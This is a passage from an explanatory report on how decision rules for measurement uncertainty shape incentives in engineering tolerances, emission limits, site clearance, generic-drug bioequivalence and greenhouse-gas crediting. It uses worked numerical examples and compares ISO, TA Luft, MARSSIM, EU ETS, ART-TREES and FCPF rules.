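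Traders have no say in who does the first official test, but EU law gives them the right to a second expert opinion at their own expense, which can include a new analysis. A deduction based on each laboratory's own U would be easiest to exploit at this stage. With the default, a trader whose batch had a reading of 2.2 can still hope for a lower reading from another laboratory, but not for a larger deduction.

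## What changes when uncertainty counts against whoever claims conformity?

Engineers who buy and sell machined parts use a rule under which a poor measurement hurts the side that made it. A supplier who claims that a part is good, or a customer who claims that it is bad, must prove the claim despite the uncertainty of their own gauge.

The rule comes from *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that engineers usually cite as ISO 14253-1. ISO confirmed this third edition in 2023, and it remains current.

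### A shaft and two gauges

Suppose a drawing calls for a steel shaft 20 mm in diameter, give or take 0.05 mm, so a true diameter from 19.95 to 20.05 mm conforms. The supplier's gauge has a standard uncertainty, u, of 0.005 mm, so its expanded uncertainty, U, is 0.010 mm. Under the older default of k = 2, the supplier's readings had to be inside both limits by at least the full U, so only readings from 19.96 to 20.04 mm proved conformity.

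The current edition, ISO (2017), replaced that default with a conformance probability of 95 percent. For normally distributed errors and a reading near one limit, this requires a margin of 1.645u, or about 0.008 mm. The customer needs the same margin on the other side of the limit to prove that a shaft is bad. Near the upper limit, the outcomes are:

| Reading (mm) | Can the supplier prove conformity? | Can a customer with an equally good gauge prove nonconformity? |
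|---|---|---|
| 20.040 | Yes | No |
| 20.045 | No | No |
| 20.055 | No | No |
| 20.060 | No | Yes |

The change was meant to keep the risk of a false pass constant. A margin of 2u holds that risk to 2.3 percent when the tolerance is wide. But if the whole tolerance is only 4u wide, only a reading in the exact middle passes, and its risk is 4.6 percent because the true size could lie beyond either limit.

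When a reading falls between about 20.042 and 20.058 mm, neither side can prove its case. A customer who measures a shaft at 20.045 mm cannot reject it, and if they resell it, they become the supplier and cannot prove that it conforms. The first edition, ISO (1998), therefore advised the two sides to agree beforehand on how to handle such results. The current edition also gives guidance on when to make such an agreement. The 95 percent figure is only a default, so a contract can set another.

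A bad gauge puts its owner at a disadvantage. Suppose the supplier's shafts have true diameters that average 20 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, so 1.2 percent of them are outside the tolerance. The supplier has to hold back about 4 percent of production with the gauge above, and 31 percent with a gauge three times as uncertain. A customer with the worse gauge couldn't prove that a shaft was too large until it measured about 20.075 mm.

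The deduction rule in emissions law puts the authority in a position like the customer's, because the authority claims a breach and uncertainty counts against that claim. But the authority usually relies on a measurement that the plant arranged. If a customer could prove a shaft out of specification only with the supplier's gauge, the supplier would benefit from keeping a gauge with high uncertainty.

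### How wide should the guard band be?

The OIML guide (JCGM 106) leaves the width of the supplier's margin, or guard band, to whoever sets the acceptable risk. ILAC-G8 (2019), guidance from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, lists several widths for laboratories to choose from. With no guard band, the risk that an accepted item does not conform can reach 50 percent. A band of 0.83U, which matches ISO's 95 percent default, limits that risk to 5 percent, and a band equal to U limits it to 2.5 percent. ILAC-G8 also lists a negative guard band, which is the deduction rule.

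Where no law or standard fixes the decision rule, the laboratory has to agree on one with its customer. That works well when a factory wants to know whether its gauges are sound, but it would work badly for a plant with a legal limit, because the regulated party would then be the customer and help choose the rule.

JCGM 106 and ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a general standard for assessing conformity, also differ in what they count as evidence. JCGM 106 takes a Bayesian approach, which can combine a reading with what the parties already know about the item. The ISO standard takes a frequentist approach, based on how often a procedure would give wrong answers. For a shaft that measures 20.044 mm, the reading alone gives a probability of conformity of about 88 percent, too low for the 95 percent default. If the supplier's shafts do average 20 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, the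 probability rises to 96 percent and the shaft passes. Using a good production record this way is fair, but the customer then has to check the record as well as the gauge.

### Precision starts to pay

For a quantity with only an upper limit, the supplier's rule is the addition rule. With a true level m, a limit L and errors of standard deviation s, a reading passes if it is no higher than L − ks. The chance of passing is therefore

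P = Φ((L − m)/s − k)

which differs from the deduction-rule formula only in the sign of k. With L = 100 and k = 1.96, the results are:

| s | m = 85 | m = 95 | m = 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 32% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 11% | 4% | 0.3% |

These figures mirror those for the deduction rule. A plant 15 below the limit now fails exactly as often as a plant 15 above it passed under that rule.

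An operator who wants to pass 95 percent of tests has to run the plant at L − 3.6s, which is 82 with the best of these instruments and 28 with the worst. The best instrument therefore lets the plant emit more, by 54 percent of the limit. Under the deduction rule, switching from the good instrument to the bad one gained the operator about 5 percent. The operator also benefits from repeating measurements, because averaging them reduces s. Some carbon credit programs create a related incentive by awarding fewer credits for uncertain estimates.

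The table also shows how harsh the rule is near the limit. *Statistical Methods* accepts that keeping false passes rare leaves a party that only just conforms with a large risk of failing to prove it. To reduce that risk, the standard has the laboratory take a second measurement, but only if the uncertainty interval from the first includes the limit, and combine the two results. For the plant at 85 with s = 10, averaging the two results raises the chance of passing from 32 to about 60 percent, if the errors are independent. For a plant exactly at the limit, the chance rises from 2.5 to about 4.2 percent. ISO provides a single-stage procedure for cases where even that increase is unacceptable.

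### Understated uncertainty and unrecorded retests

Under the addition rule, a laboratory helps its client by understating the uncertainty. The plant at 85 with s = 10 has a true U of 19.6. If the laboratory states a U of zero, the plant's chance of passing rises from 32 to 93 percent. A plant at 105 with the same instrument passes 0.7 percent of its tests with the true U, 16 percent with a stated U of 5, and 31 percent with a stated U of zero.

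A plant can understate U only down to zero, however. At zero, the addition rule becomes the face-value rule, under which a plant above its limit passes fewer than half of its tests unless the readings are biased. Under the deduction rule, a plant can overstate U by any amount unless there is a cap.

Understated uncertainty is also easier to catch than overstated uncertainty. If a laboratory misses the reference value in a proficiency test by 10, the error casts doubt on a claimed U of 2 but is consistent with a claimed U of 40. Shifting the incentive from overstatement to understatement is therefore an improvement in itself, provided that someone organizes such tests. They have to cover the whole measurement, including the sampling, because a laboratory can analyze a prepared sample well and still put its probe in the wrong part of the stack.

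The rule even affects how carefully a laboratory estimates U. LANUK's *Bericht über die Durchführung von Emissionsmessungen* (2011), a German model report for emission tests, gives a coverage factor of 2.086 when the estimate rests on 20 pairs of duplicate measurements. The factor exceeds 1.96 because the standard deviation from 20 pairs is itself uncertain. With five pairs, the factor would be 2.571. A laboratory that takes fewer duplicate measurements therefore tends to get a larger U, which hurts its client under the addition rule and helps its client under the deduction rule.

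Retesting is harder to prevent. As noise grows, every plant's chance of passing approaches 2.5 percent, even if the plant is far above its limit. At 2.5 percent, an operator who could run 28 independent tests and report only the best would have an even chance of at least one pass. With less noise, a plant above its limit needs more tests. At s = 20, a plant at 101 needs 31 tests for an even chance and a plant at 115 needs about 206, while at s = 5 the plant at 115 would need roughly two million.

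Whether this matters depends on what a test costs. Few operators will pay for 31 stack tests, but someone with a cheap test and a private laboratory might. If the authority knows the number of attempts, it can correct for them by raising k. To hold the overall risk at 2.5 percent for a plant at its limit that may take 28 tests, k has to rise from 1.96 to about 3.12. Averaging all 28 results would be better, because it uses the failed tests as evidence, while a higher k only makes each test harder to pass. Either remedy needs a complete record of the tests, which an authority can get by requiring operators to announce each one before it starts.

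### Noise that nobody can remove

The addition rule works best when the regulated party can buy more precision, which isn't always possible. In the INERIS tests, for example, the reference method for hydrogen chloride had an uncertainty of 100 percent at the incinerator limit of 10 mg/m³. If the uncertainty stayed at 10 mg/m³ for cleaner gas, only a reading of zero would pass. For dust, where INERIS found an uncertainty of 60 percent, the highest passing reading would be 4 mg/m³ on the same assumption. An operator might have to install equipment that the limit was never meant to require, or might be unable to comply.

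A legislature could raise the limit to compensate, but this would loosen the rule for anyone with better instruments. If it raised a limit of 100 to 120 to offset a typical U of 20, a plant with a U of 5 could pass with a reading of 115. *Statistical Methods* advises against building uncertainty into a limit, even implicitly. It is cleaner to base the limit on the harm a pollutant does and deal separately with the cases that nobody can measure well.

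### German air quality rules

Germany's TA Luft, the technical instructions that authorities apply to many industrial plants, appears at first to combine the addition and deduction rules. The current text is the *Neufassung der Ersten Allgemeinen Verwaltungsvorschrift zum Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz* (2021), from the Bundesministerium für Umwelt, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit, the federal environment ministry. For periodic tests, a plant exceeds its limit if any single result minus U is above it. The plant "surely" complies (*sicher eingehalten*) if every result plus U is at or below the limit. With a limit of 20 mg/m³ and a U of 3, single readings would lead to these outcomes:

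| Reading | Minus U | Plus U | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 19 | Surely complies |
| 19 | 16 | 22 | Check of the method, then passes |
| 22 | 19 | 25 | Check of the method, then passes |
| 24 | 21 | 27 | Exceeds the limit |

In the middle zone, unless something about the plant explains the results, someone has to check the test planning, the sampling location, and whether the method, especially its uncertainty, reflects the state of the art. If everything is in order, the authority subtracts U in the operator's favor. So the TA Luft is a deduction rule with a check attached, and adding U determines only whether the check is necessary. The clause contains no verdict for a plant whose method fails the check.

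The inspection does give operators some reason to measure well. At a plant with a true level of 15, about 10 percent of single readings fall in the middle zone if U is 3, and about 77 percent if U is 8. But the check is not very demanding. According to LAI's *Vollzugsfragen zur TA Luft* (2025), guidance from the working group of federal and state authorities, the testing laboratory itself explains in its report whether the method meets the requirements. If the explanation is plausible and easy to follow, the authority need not look further. So the operator's contractor supplies the reading, its uncertainty and the assessment of whether that uncertainty is acceptable.

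Permits issued under the 2002 version of the TA Luft sounded stricter, typically stating that a plant met its requirements if every result plus U was within the limit. LAI regards the 2021 text as only a clarification, so these permits need no change. That reading is defensible because the old sentence described when a plant complied but not what followed if a result was within U of the limit. In practice, it settles the open question in the operator's favor. A reading of 22 against a limit of 20 did not prove compliance under the old wording, but it passes under the new wording once the method has been found sound.

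Reports from German laboratories give both the reading minus its uncertainty U and the reading plus U, so readers can see whether the choice of decision rule affects the verdict. In LANUK's model report, a reading of 15.1 mg/m³ of organic carbon with a U of 0.7 appears as 14 and 16 after rounding, next to a limit of 20. In a real report, DEKRA (2024) lists 97 and 105 mg/m³ of nitrogen oxides for a BASF chemical plant in Ludwigshafen, against a limit of 200. Both values are below the limit, so the choice of rule would not change the verdict on this plant.

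The TA Luft is stricter when an operator wants to test less often. Some refinery furnaces need annual tests for dust and nitrogen oxides, but may switch to one every three years if the upper confidence limit for the 90th percentile of their readings, at 50 percent confidence, is within the emission limit. Measurement noise makes it harder to qualify because it spreads out the readings and raises their 90th percentile. Suppose the limit is 100 and a furnace's emissions average 80, with a standard deviation of 10. If the measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, the 90th percentile of a long series of readings is about 94 and the furnace qualifies. If the noise is 15, the percentile is about 103 and the annual tests continue.

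The 50 percent confidence level is lenient, since an estimate at that level is about as likely to be too low as too high. But LAI advises authorities to use all the individual results from several rounds of testing, which stops an operator from picking only the good ones.

### Contaminated until shown clean

American authorities face a similar choice when the owner of a nuclear site wants to release the land for other uses. Four federal agencies wrote the Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual, or MARSSIM, for such cases. Under its Scenario A, surveyors assume that contamination exceeds the release limit unless the data show otherwise, while under Scenario B they assume that the site meets the limit unless the data show that it does not.

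The difference is greatest when there are few samples. The next table uses a simple test of the average, with a limit of 100, a standard deviation of 40 between samples and a 5 percent error rate at the limit. (The manual's own tests do not assume a normal distribution, but the pattern is the same.)

| Samples | Scenario A: clean site (80) passes | Scenario A: contaminated site (120) passes | Scenario B: clean site (80) passes | Scenario B: contaminated site (120) passes |
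|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 74% |
| 25 | 80% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The starting assumption almost entirely determines the result with four samples but hardly matters with a hundred. Under Scenario A, the owner of a clean site has a strong incentive to pay for the extra samples, whereas under Scenario B, the owner of a contaminated site would rather stop at four.

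MARSSIM calls for more samples when measurements are less precise. Before a survey, the planners divide the gap between the limit and the level they expect to find by the standard deviation of the samples. For one of the manual's standard tests, with 5 percent error rates in both directions, they need 15 samples if the gap is two standard deviations, 29 if it is one, and 89 if it is half of one. These numbers include a margin for lost or unusable samples. An owner can reduce the number of samples with better measurements or a more thorough clean-up, but better instruments can't remove the variation that comes from the soil itself.

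Scenario B is mainly for limits so close to natural background radiation that surveyors can barely tell the two apart. At such limits, the owner of a clean site might never be able to prove it is clean under Scenario A. Reversing the burden of proof is reasonable in these cases, but it again rewards a weak survey. Scenario B therefore needs a separate requirement for statistical power, the probability that the survey would detect an exceedance of a given size.

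### How generic drugs stopped passing by default

Drug regulators once used a test that small, noisy studies could pass, but later replaced it. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it delivers about the same amount of the active ingredient to the bloodstream at about the same rate. Volunteers usually take both products at different times, and the company compares the concentrations of the ingredient in their blood.

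The first approach was to assume the generic and the original were the same, and to pass the generic if the data showed no statistically significant difference. A study with few volunteers rarely finds a significant difference, so the generic usually passes. Suppose regulators want to exclude generics that differ from the original by more than 20 percent, and one differs by 25 percent. It passes about 0.1 percent of the time if the standard error of the comparison is 5 percentage points, and 62 percent of the time if the standard error is 15 points.

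Regulators tried to fix this by also requiring enough statistical power to give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference. This in effect capped uncertainty by excluding the noisiest studies, but it still rewarded noise below the cap. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, examined the problem in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach for Assessing the Equivalence of Average Bioavailability* (1987).

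The two one-sided tests turn the burden of proof around. One starts from the assumption that the generic delivers at least 20 percent less than the original, and the other that it delivers at least 20 percent more. The company has to reject both, each at the 5 percent level. This is the same as requiring a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −20 and +20 percent, just as the supplier of a shaft needs a reading well inside both limits. By a large-sample approximation, the biggest observed difference that passes is:

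| Standard error (percentage points) | Test of difference | Test of difference with 80% power | Two one-sided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 8.5 |
| 15 | 29.4 | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |

The older tests penalized good research. A company with a very precise study could fail because of a difference of 5 percent, which no patient would notice, while a company with a sloppier study passed with 13. Under Schuirmann's procedure, the precise study has more room and the sloppy one has less. Regulators adopted it, and the usual criterion today is a 90 percent confidence interval between 80 and 125 percent for the ratio of the two products. (The limits are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, because 1/0.8 is 1.25.)

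The requirement is hard to meet for drugs whose absorption varies a lot between doses, even in the same person. If the true ratio is 95 percent and the variation within a person is 30 percent, a standard study needs about 40 volunteers for an 80 percent chance of success. At 60 percent variation, it needs about 130. It is hard to justify exposing that many healthy people to a drug to prove what is probably true.

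European regulators therefore allow wider limits for the peak concentration of highly variable drugs, up to about 70 to 143 percent. How much wider depends on how much the original product varies when the same people take it repeatedly, so a company cannot get wider limits merely by recruiting fewer volunteers. Careless work could still inflate the measured variation, and the company has to show that the variation is not the result of a few outliers.

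## How do greenhouse gas rules make uncertainty costly?

Most greenhouse gas rules put a price on each tonne of emissions, so they can charge more as measurement gets worse instead of only passing or failing it. In an emissions trading system, a plant must hand over one allowance, a tradable permit, for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO₂) it emits. In a crediting program, a project earns one credit for each tonne of emissions it prevents or removes from the air, and buyers use the credits to offset their own emissions.

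Rule-makers can deal with uncertainty in three ways. They can require a minimum precision. They can replace missing or weak data with an estimate unfavorable to whoever reports it, which is called conservative substitution. Or they can subtract part of the uncertainty from the credits a project would otherwise earn.

### Precision tiers in emissions trading

Most plants in the EU Emissions Trading System calculate their CO₂ from the fuel they burn, so errors in the scale or meter that measures the fuel affect the result. The EU's monitoring regulation sets four tiers of maximum uncertainty for this measurement. The UK government's *UKETS02 MRR/FAR* (2025) lists them in its guidance for the British trading system, which uses a modified version of the same regulation. The next table applies the tiers to an example from the European Commission's *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2021),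 a plant that burns 280,000 tonnes of coal a year. The last column assumes 2.4 tonnes of CO₂ per tonne of coal.

| Tier | Maximum uncertainty of the yearly fuel total | In tonnes of coal | In tonnes of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 21,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 5% | 14,000 | 34,000 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 7,000 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4,200 | 10,000 |

The percentages are for 95 percent confidence and cover bias as well as random error.

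Larger emitters have to meet higher tiers. Under the EU regulation, a plant that emits more than 50,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year normally needs the highest tier for its main fuels, while a smaller one can use tier 1 or 2, depending on the fuel. Plants below 25,000 tonnes need only tier 1 and do not have to submit an uncertainty assessment. In Britain, these plants can calculate their emissions from their gas bills.

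Any operator may use a lower tier after showing the regulator that the required one is technically impossible or too expensive. Unlike EU water law, the emissions trading rules have a formula for what counts as too expensive. The regulator multiplies the improvement in uncertainty by the plant's annual emissions and a reference price for allowances, then compares the result with the yearly cost of the better equipment. The coal plant emits 672,000 tonnes a year. If its scale has an uncertainty of 2.5 percent, reducing that to 1.5 percent is worth 1 percent of those emissions, or about €540,000 a year at €80 a tonne. A better scale that costs less than that per year does not count as too expensive. For a plant that emits 10,000 tonnes a year, the same improvement is worth €8,000.

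The formula places a generous value on precision, because it treats a percentage point of uncertainty as if it were a percentage point of unreported emissions. An operator who already meets the tier owes no extra allowances for the random error that remains. Under the European Commission's guidance, the operator cannot surrender "N ± x%" allowances, only N. If the coal plant's scale is off by 1 percent, the operator surrenders about 6,700 allowances too many in a year when it reads high and too few in a year when it reads low, and over time these errors cancel.

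The Commission concludes that reducing x as far as possible is in everybody's interest, but this is doubtful for the operator. A company that dislikes surprises might pay something for a steadier number, but one that cares only about its average costs has no reason to improve on 1.5 percent.

When every tonne has the same price, a plant has no reason to prefer a worse scale, because there is no cutoff that a random error could help it meet. This is an advantage over the deduction rule for chimneys. Random errors also largely cancel between plants. If 100 plants of equal size each have an independent uncertainty of 1.5 percent, the uncertainty of their combined emissions is only 0.15 percent.

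Bias doesn't cancel out, so a scale that reads 1 percent low every year saves the coal plant about €540,000 a year at the same price. The scale can still be within the tier 4 limit, and calibration and outside verification are therefore needed to catch the error.

### Estimates that count against the reporter

To keep operators from gaining by losing inconvenient data, the EU regulation requires them to fill gaps with conservative estimates. Where a plant measures its greenhouse gases directly in the stack, the operator must replace a missing concentration with the average plus two standard deviations. If the CO₂ concentration averages 10 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5, each missing hour counts as 11 percent. For a plant the size of the coal plant, 200 missing hours out of 8,000 would add 0.25 percent to the year's emissions, or about 1,700 allowances. A noisy monitor raises the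 substitute value further, since its scatter is part of the standard deviation. If an operator submits no verified report, the authority makes its own conservative estimate of the plant's emissions.

The weakness is that the operator may know what the plant was doing when the data disappeared. If the true concentration in those hours was 12 percent, a substitute value of 11 percent favors the operator. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring that, if conditions were unusual, the average come from a period with similar conditions.

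The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of developed countries, applied the same idea to whole nations. Expert reviewers could replace part of a country's emissions inventory if it was incomplete or did not follow the agreed methods, after giving the country a chance to fix it. Under guidance adopted in 2005, they had to multiply their own estimate by a factor that was further from 1 the more uncertain the estimate was. At an uncertainty of 30 to 50 percent, the factor was 1.12 for a year in which the limit applied, so an estimate of 10 million tonnes became 11.2 million. For the base year, the factor was 0.89, because a country's limit was a percentage of its base-year emissions and a high base-year figure would have allowed it to emit more.

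These factors were fairly mild. They correspond to the ends of an interval that contains the true value half the time, which leaves a one-in-four chance that the true value was worse for the country than the adjusted figure. A government that knew its emissions were far above the reviewers' estimate would have benefited from accepting the adjustment.

### Deducting uncertainty from forest credits

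A project that sells credits claims a number of tonnes, and crediting programs often count measurement uncertainty against that claim, as the addition rule does for a supplier of machine parts. But the seller loses some of the credits instead of failing outright.

The Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) issues credits to countries and provinces that reduce deforestation. (REDD+ is the United Nations' name for efforts to cut emissions from forest loss.) Its standard, TREES, compares a government's forest emissions with their average over an earlier reference period and awards credits for the difference. According to ART-TREES project team's *Monte Carlo Simulation Tools for REDD+ Uncertainty Estimates* (2024), version 2.0 of the standard deducts this share of the credits:

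deduction = 0.524417 × H / 1.645006

H is the half-width of the 90 percent confidence interval, as a percentage of the estimate. Suppose a country cuts its emissions from 10 million tonnes a year to 8 million, and H is 30 percent of the 2 million tonnes saved. The deduction is 0.524417 × 30 / 1.645006, or about 9.6 percent, so the country loses 191,000 of its 2 million credits.

Dividing by 1.645 turns the half-width into a standard uncertainty, here 18.2 percent. The other constant, 0.524, sets the confidence level, because 70 percent of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.524 standard deviations below the average. So if the estimate is unbiased, there is a 70 percent chance that the true reduction is at least as large as the number of credits issued.

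Version 2.0 dates from 2021, and ART has since adopted a successor, whose safeguards for local people are discussed in Rainforest Foundation US's *TREES 3.0*. In comments for the German research institute Oeko-Institut, *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025) object that the draft makes the deduction more than two thirds smaller than it would be at the 90 percent confidence level. The draft seems to have kept the old formula, whose constants give a reduction of 68 percent, since they deduct 9.6 percent where the full half-width is 30 percent. The final text may differ from the draft.

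The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF) is more lenient. It states uncertainty in the same form (FCPF 2020), but according to *REDD+ Uncertainty Training*, it deducts nothing for uncertainty up to 15 percent. As uncertainty rises further, it deducts 4, 8 and then 12 percent of the credits, up to a maximum of 15 percent.

| Half-width of the 90% interval | Deduction under TREES 2.0 | Deduction under the FCPF standard |
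|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 4% |
| 40% | 12.8% | 8% |
| 80% | 25.5% | 12% |
| 150% | 47.8% | 15% |

Under the TREES formula, every percentage point of uncertainty adds the same amount to the deduction. Under FCPF rules, a country that lowers its uncertainty from 59 to 31 percent keeps the same deduction, while going from 31 to 30 percent halves it. The training course defends the 15 percent maximum deduction because it lets a country report a very high uncertainty in full without a further penalty, and still leaves it a reason to improve. The point about full reporting is fair, but a country at 200 percent uncertainty doesn't get a smaller deduction until it falls to 100 percent.

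Such high figures are plausible because a reduction is the difference between two larger numbers. Suppose the 10 million tonnes and the 8 million each have an uncertainty of 10 percent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The uncertainty of the difference is then √(1² + 0.8² − 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.8), or about 0.92 million tonnes, which is 46 percent of the 2 million saved. A standard's deduction therefore depends heavily on which uncertainty it uses. Yanai et al. (2020) found that FCPF based its deduction on the uncertainty of the reduction, while ART's rules at the time used the uncertainties of the two emission levels.

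At the end of each crediting period, a government can recalculate the deduction on its total savings since joining, and ART gives back any credits it deducted in excess. If the country above saves 2 million tonnes a year for five years and each year's error is independent, the half-width for the total is 30/√5, or 13.4 percent, and the deduction falls from 9.6 to 4.3 percent. The country gets back about 530,000 of the 956,000 credits it had lost. If the error is the same every year, for example because all five estimates use the same figure for the carbon in a hectare of forest, the country should get nothing back.

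### Does better measurement pay?

Halving H from 30 to 15 percent would earn this country about 96,000 more credits a year, worth $956,000 at an assumed price of $10 each. If most of the uncertainty comes from sampling trees in field plots, halving it takes four times as many plots. A country with 300 plots would need 900 more, which would pay for themselves if each cost less than about $1,060 a year. For a project that saves only 20,000 tonnes a year, the limit would be about $11 a plot, which would almost never cover the cost of surveying one.

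The best evidence on what developers do comes from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which the Kyoto Protocol created so that projects in developing countries could sell credits to richer ones. In *Review of monitoring uncertainty requirements in the CDM*, Shishlov and Bellassen (2014) studied the ten most-used sets of calculation rules, which covered over 80 percent of registered projects. They counted how many of the key quantities in these rules carried a discount for uncertainty, using fractions when the discount applied to only some components of a quantity. By this method, which they called coarse, the total was about 3 out of 41.

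For grid-connected renewable power, by far the largest category, the count was 0.13 out of 3 or 4. Many rules used default values from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), usually taken from the cautious end of their range, but most gave developers no way to recover the difference by making a more precise estimate. One set of rules, for nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants, had an explicit discount based on overall uncertainty, but in 2013 the CDM replaced it with rules that did not mention uncertainty. Shishlov and Bellassen found that lower uncertainty often did not bring developers more credits under the rules, although people in the industry commonly assumed it would.

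So most CDM projects faced the same kind of rule as fuel meters in emissions trading. A developer had to reach a set precision, such as a 10 percent margin of error in surveys, and gained nothing by measuring more precisely.

Projects that gave households efficient light bulbs are an exception, because developers could either measure or accept a penalty. The early rules required samples of at least 100 households in each of four groups, with a meter on every lamp. No project registered under one version of these rules in the first two years. In 2008 the CDM added an option that let developers use cautious assumptions, including that each lamp burned for 3.5 hours a day. Shishlov and Bellassen cite a calculation for an Indian project in which these assumptions reduced the credits by about 30 percent. Even so, 36 of the 42 registered lighting projects used the new rules.

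A 30 percent loss, three times the TREES deduction at a half-width of 30 percent, was therefore not enough to make most of these developers measure. But metering lamps in thousands of homes is unusually difficult, and a forest agency that already has survey teams in the field might respond to a much smaller penalty.

Developers of efficient cook stove projects could estimate the emissions saved by observing families cooking for several days, having a local cook prepare a typical meal, or boiling water in a laboratory. Most chose the laboratory test. A study in Mexico found that this test significantly underestimated the emissions saved, so these developers, too, were probably giving up credits to avoid fieldwork.

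Shishlov and Bellassen supported a 2013 draft standard that would have introduced a general discount for measurement uncertainty. A project with uncertainty above 5 percent would have lost that full percentage of its credits. A developer at 5.1 percent would have lost 5.1 percent of its credits, while one at 4.9 percent would have lost none. Developers near the threshold would therefore have had a strong reason to measure better or to understate their uncertainty.

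### The cost for small projects

Across the CDM, monitoring, reporting and verification cost from a few cents to €1.20 or more per tonne, with small, scattered projects at the high end. Passenger surveys could raise monitoring costs for urban transport projects to as much as €144,000. In one model of carbon storage in farm soils, halving the sampling error from 10 to 5 percent raised the cost four- or fivefold, about what the square-root rule for sampling predicts.

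A strict deduction can also deny all credits to a good project. One study of cook stoves found that counting every source of uncertainty and crediting only the lower end of the 95 percent interval would leave some projects with no credits, even though the best estimate was that they reduced emissions.

Emissions trading deals with this by setting looser monitoring requirements for small plants. According to *Can CDM monitoring requirements be reduced*, the CDM's requirements were often stricter and less flexible than those of the EU system. Although that is a little odd given the sums involved, credits call for care because an overestimated credit lets its buyer emit a tonne that nobody saved, and because sellers choose whether to take part.

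As a compromise, Schneider and colleagues suggest that TREES assign a default uncertainty to every quantity and let governments replace it with a better estimate of their own. A small program could accept the default and skip the study needed for a better estimate, while a large one would have a reason to pay for it. Most of the CDM's fixed defaults could not be replaced in this way.

### Errors that the deduction leaves out

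A deduction accounts only for the uncertainty included in its formula. Schneider and colleagues argue that the largest source of uncertainty for forest credits is left out. TREES assumes that without the program, emissions would have stayed at their average for the previous five years. In their preliminary analysis of deforestation data, that average was often a poor guide to the next five years.

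Such errors cancel between power plants but not between countries, because a government earns credits when its emissions fall below the baseline and owes nothing when they rise above it. Suppose two countries each have a baseline of 10 million tonnes and neither does anything to protect its forests. Beef prices fall, and emissions in one country drop to 8 million. The other opens a new road through the forest, and its emissions rise to 12 million. The first country earns 2 million credits without any effort, and the second owes nothing. With an H of 30 percent, the deduction removes 191,000 of those credits.

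If a country's emissions without any program are normally distributed around the baseline with a standard deviation of 20 percent, a country that does nothing can expect credits equal to 8 percent of its baseline. With a standard deviation of 40 percent, it can expect 16 percent. A less predictable baseline therefore earns the seller more credits on average, the same perverse reward for uncertainty that the deduction rule gives a plant above its limit.

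Schneider and colleagues want ART to lower the baseline to allow for this uncertainty, at a 95 percent confidence level. With a standard deviation of 2 million tonnes, a one-sided margin would cut the baseline from 10 million tonnes to 6.7 million, and a country that did nothing could expect about 40,000 unearned credits a year instead of 800,000. But a country that really cut its emissions from 10 million tonnes to 8 million would earn nothing. Schneider and colleagues also recommend a minimum period of participation, so that lucky and unlucky years have more time to balance out. The draft required 20 years for credits sold to airlines under the international aviation scheme, but had no minimum for other credits. It also barred governments from raising their baselines in later periods, but this helps only if they stay in the program.

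TREES also leaves out errors in allometric equations, the formulas that convert a tree's diameter into its weight. ART reasons that the same equation applies before and after, so the error is consistent. Schneider and colleagues point out that consistency does not remove the error. If the equation overstates biomass by 10 percent, a fall in emissions from 10 million to 8 million tonnes is calculated as a fall from 11 million to 8.8 million, which raises the reduction from 2 million to 2.2 million tonnes.

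The draft left governments many choices, including the equation, and did not require them to pick the most accurate or most cautious option. Schneider and colleagues cite research on carbon projects showing that developers with this freedom often choose the values that earn them the most credits. A favorable choice can benefit a seller far more than a smaller H. In the example, eliminating the uncertainty would bring the country 191,000 credits, while an equation that gives results 10 percent too high would bring it about 181,000 at no cost, even after the deduction.

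ART has said little in reply about baselines, though it reports that it developed the uncertainty method in version 2.0 with a statistics expert. ART also has some support from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality criteria for credits. Schneider and colleagues argue that the draft of version 3.0 falls short of those criteria, but ICVCM's *Board Observations REDD Removals* (2026) confirms that the council had already approved the standard baseline method in version 2.0.

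The council has addressed governments' choice of favorable data, at least for forests that absorb carbon as they grow. ICVCM's *M49 ART TREES v2.0 Removals 2026* (2026) allows credits for these removals to carry the council's label only if ART requires auditors to compare the key data with other credible sources and publish the results. The data compared must include the removal factors, which are the rates at which forest is assumed to take up carbon. A government could still choose a high rate, but anyone could see how it compares with the alternatives.

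More countries may soon face the larger deductions. In July 2025, FCPF (2025) described a planned route for its programs to move to TREES 3.0. If the final version has kept the old formula, the deduction for a country with a half-width of 80 percent would rise from 12 to 25.5 percent, and each percentage point cut from the half-width would then reduce the deduction.

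## Who should choose the measurement method?

A government selling forest credits can gain more by picking a favorable equation than by measuring its trees more precisely. Plant operators have a similar opportunity wherever a permit lets them choose the method, the number of samples or the laboratory.

Suppose the limit is 100, a plant's true level is 110, and single samples have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The laboratory states U honestly but does not know of any bias. The authority counts a result below the limit of quantification as half that limit, as EU water law does. The plant's chances of passing are then:

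| Operator's choice | Deduction rule | Face-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four samples, unbiased method | 48% | 2% |
| One sample, unbiased method | 83% | 16% |
| Average of four samples, method that reads 5 too low | 83% | 16% |
| One sample, method that reads 5 too low | 93% | 31% |
| Average of four samples, method that cannot quantify less than 120 | over 99% | 99% |

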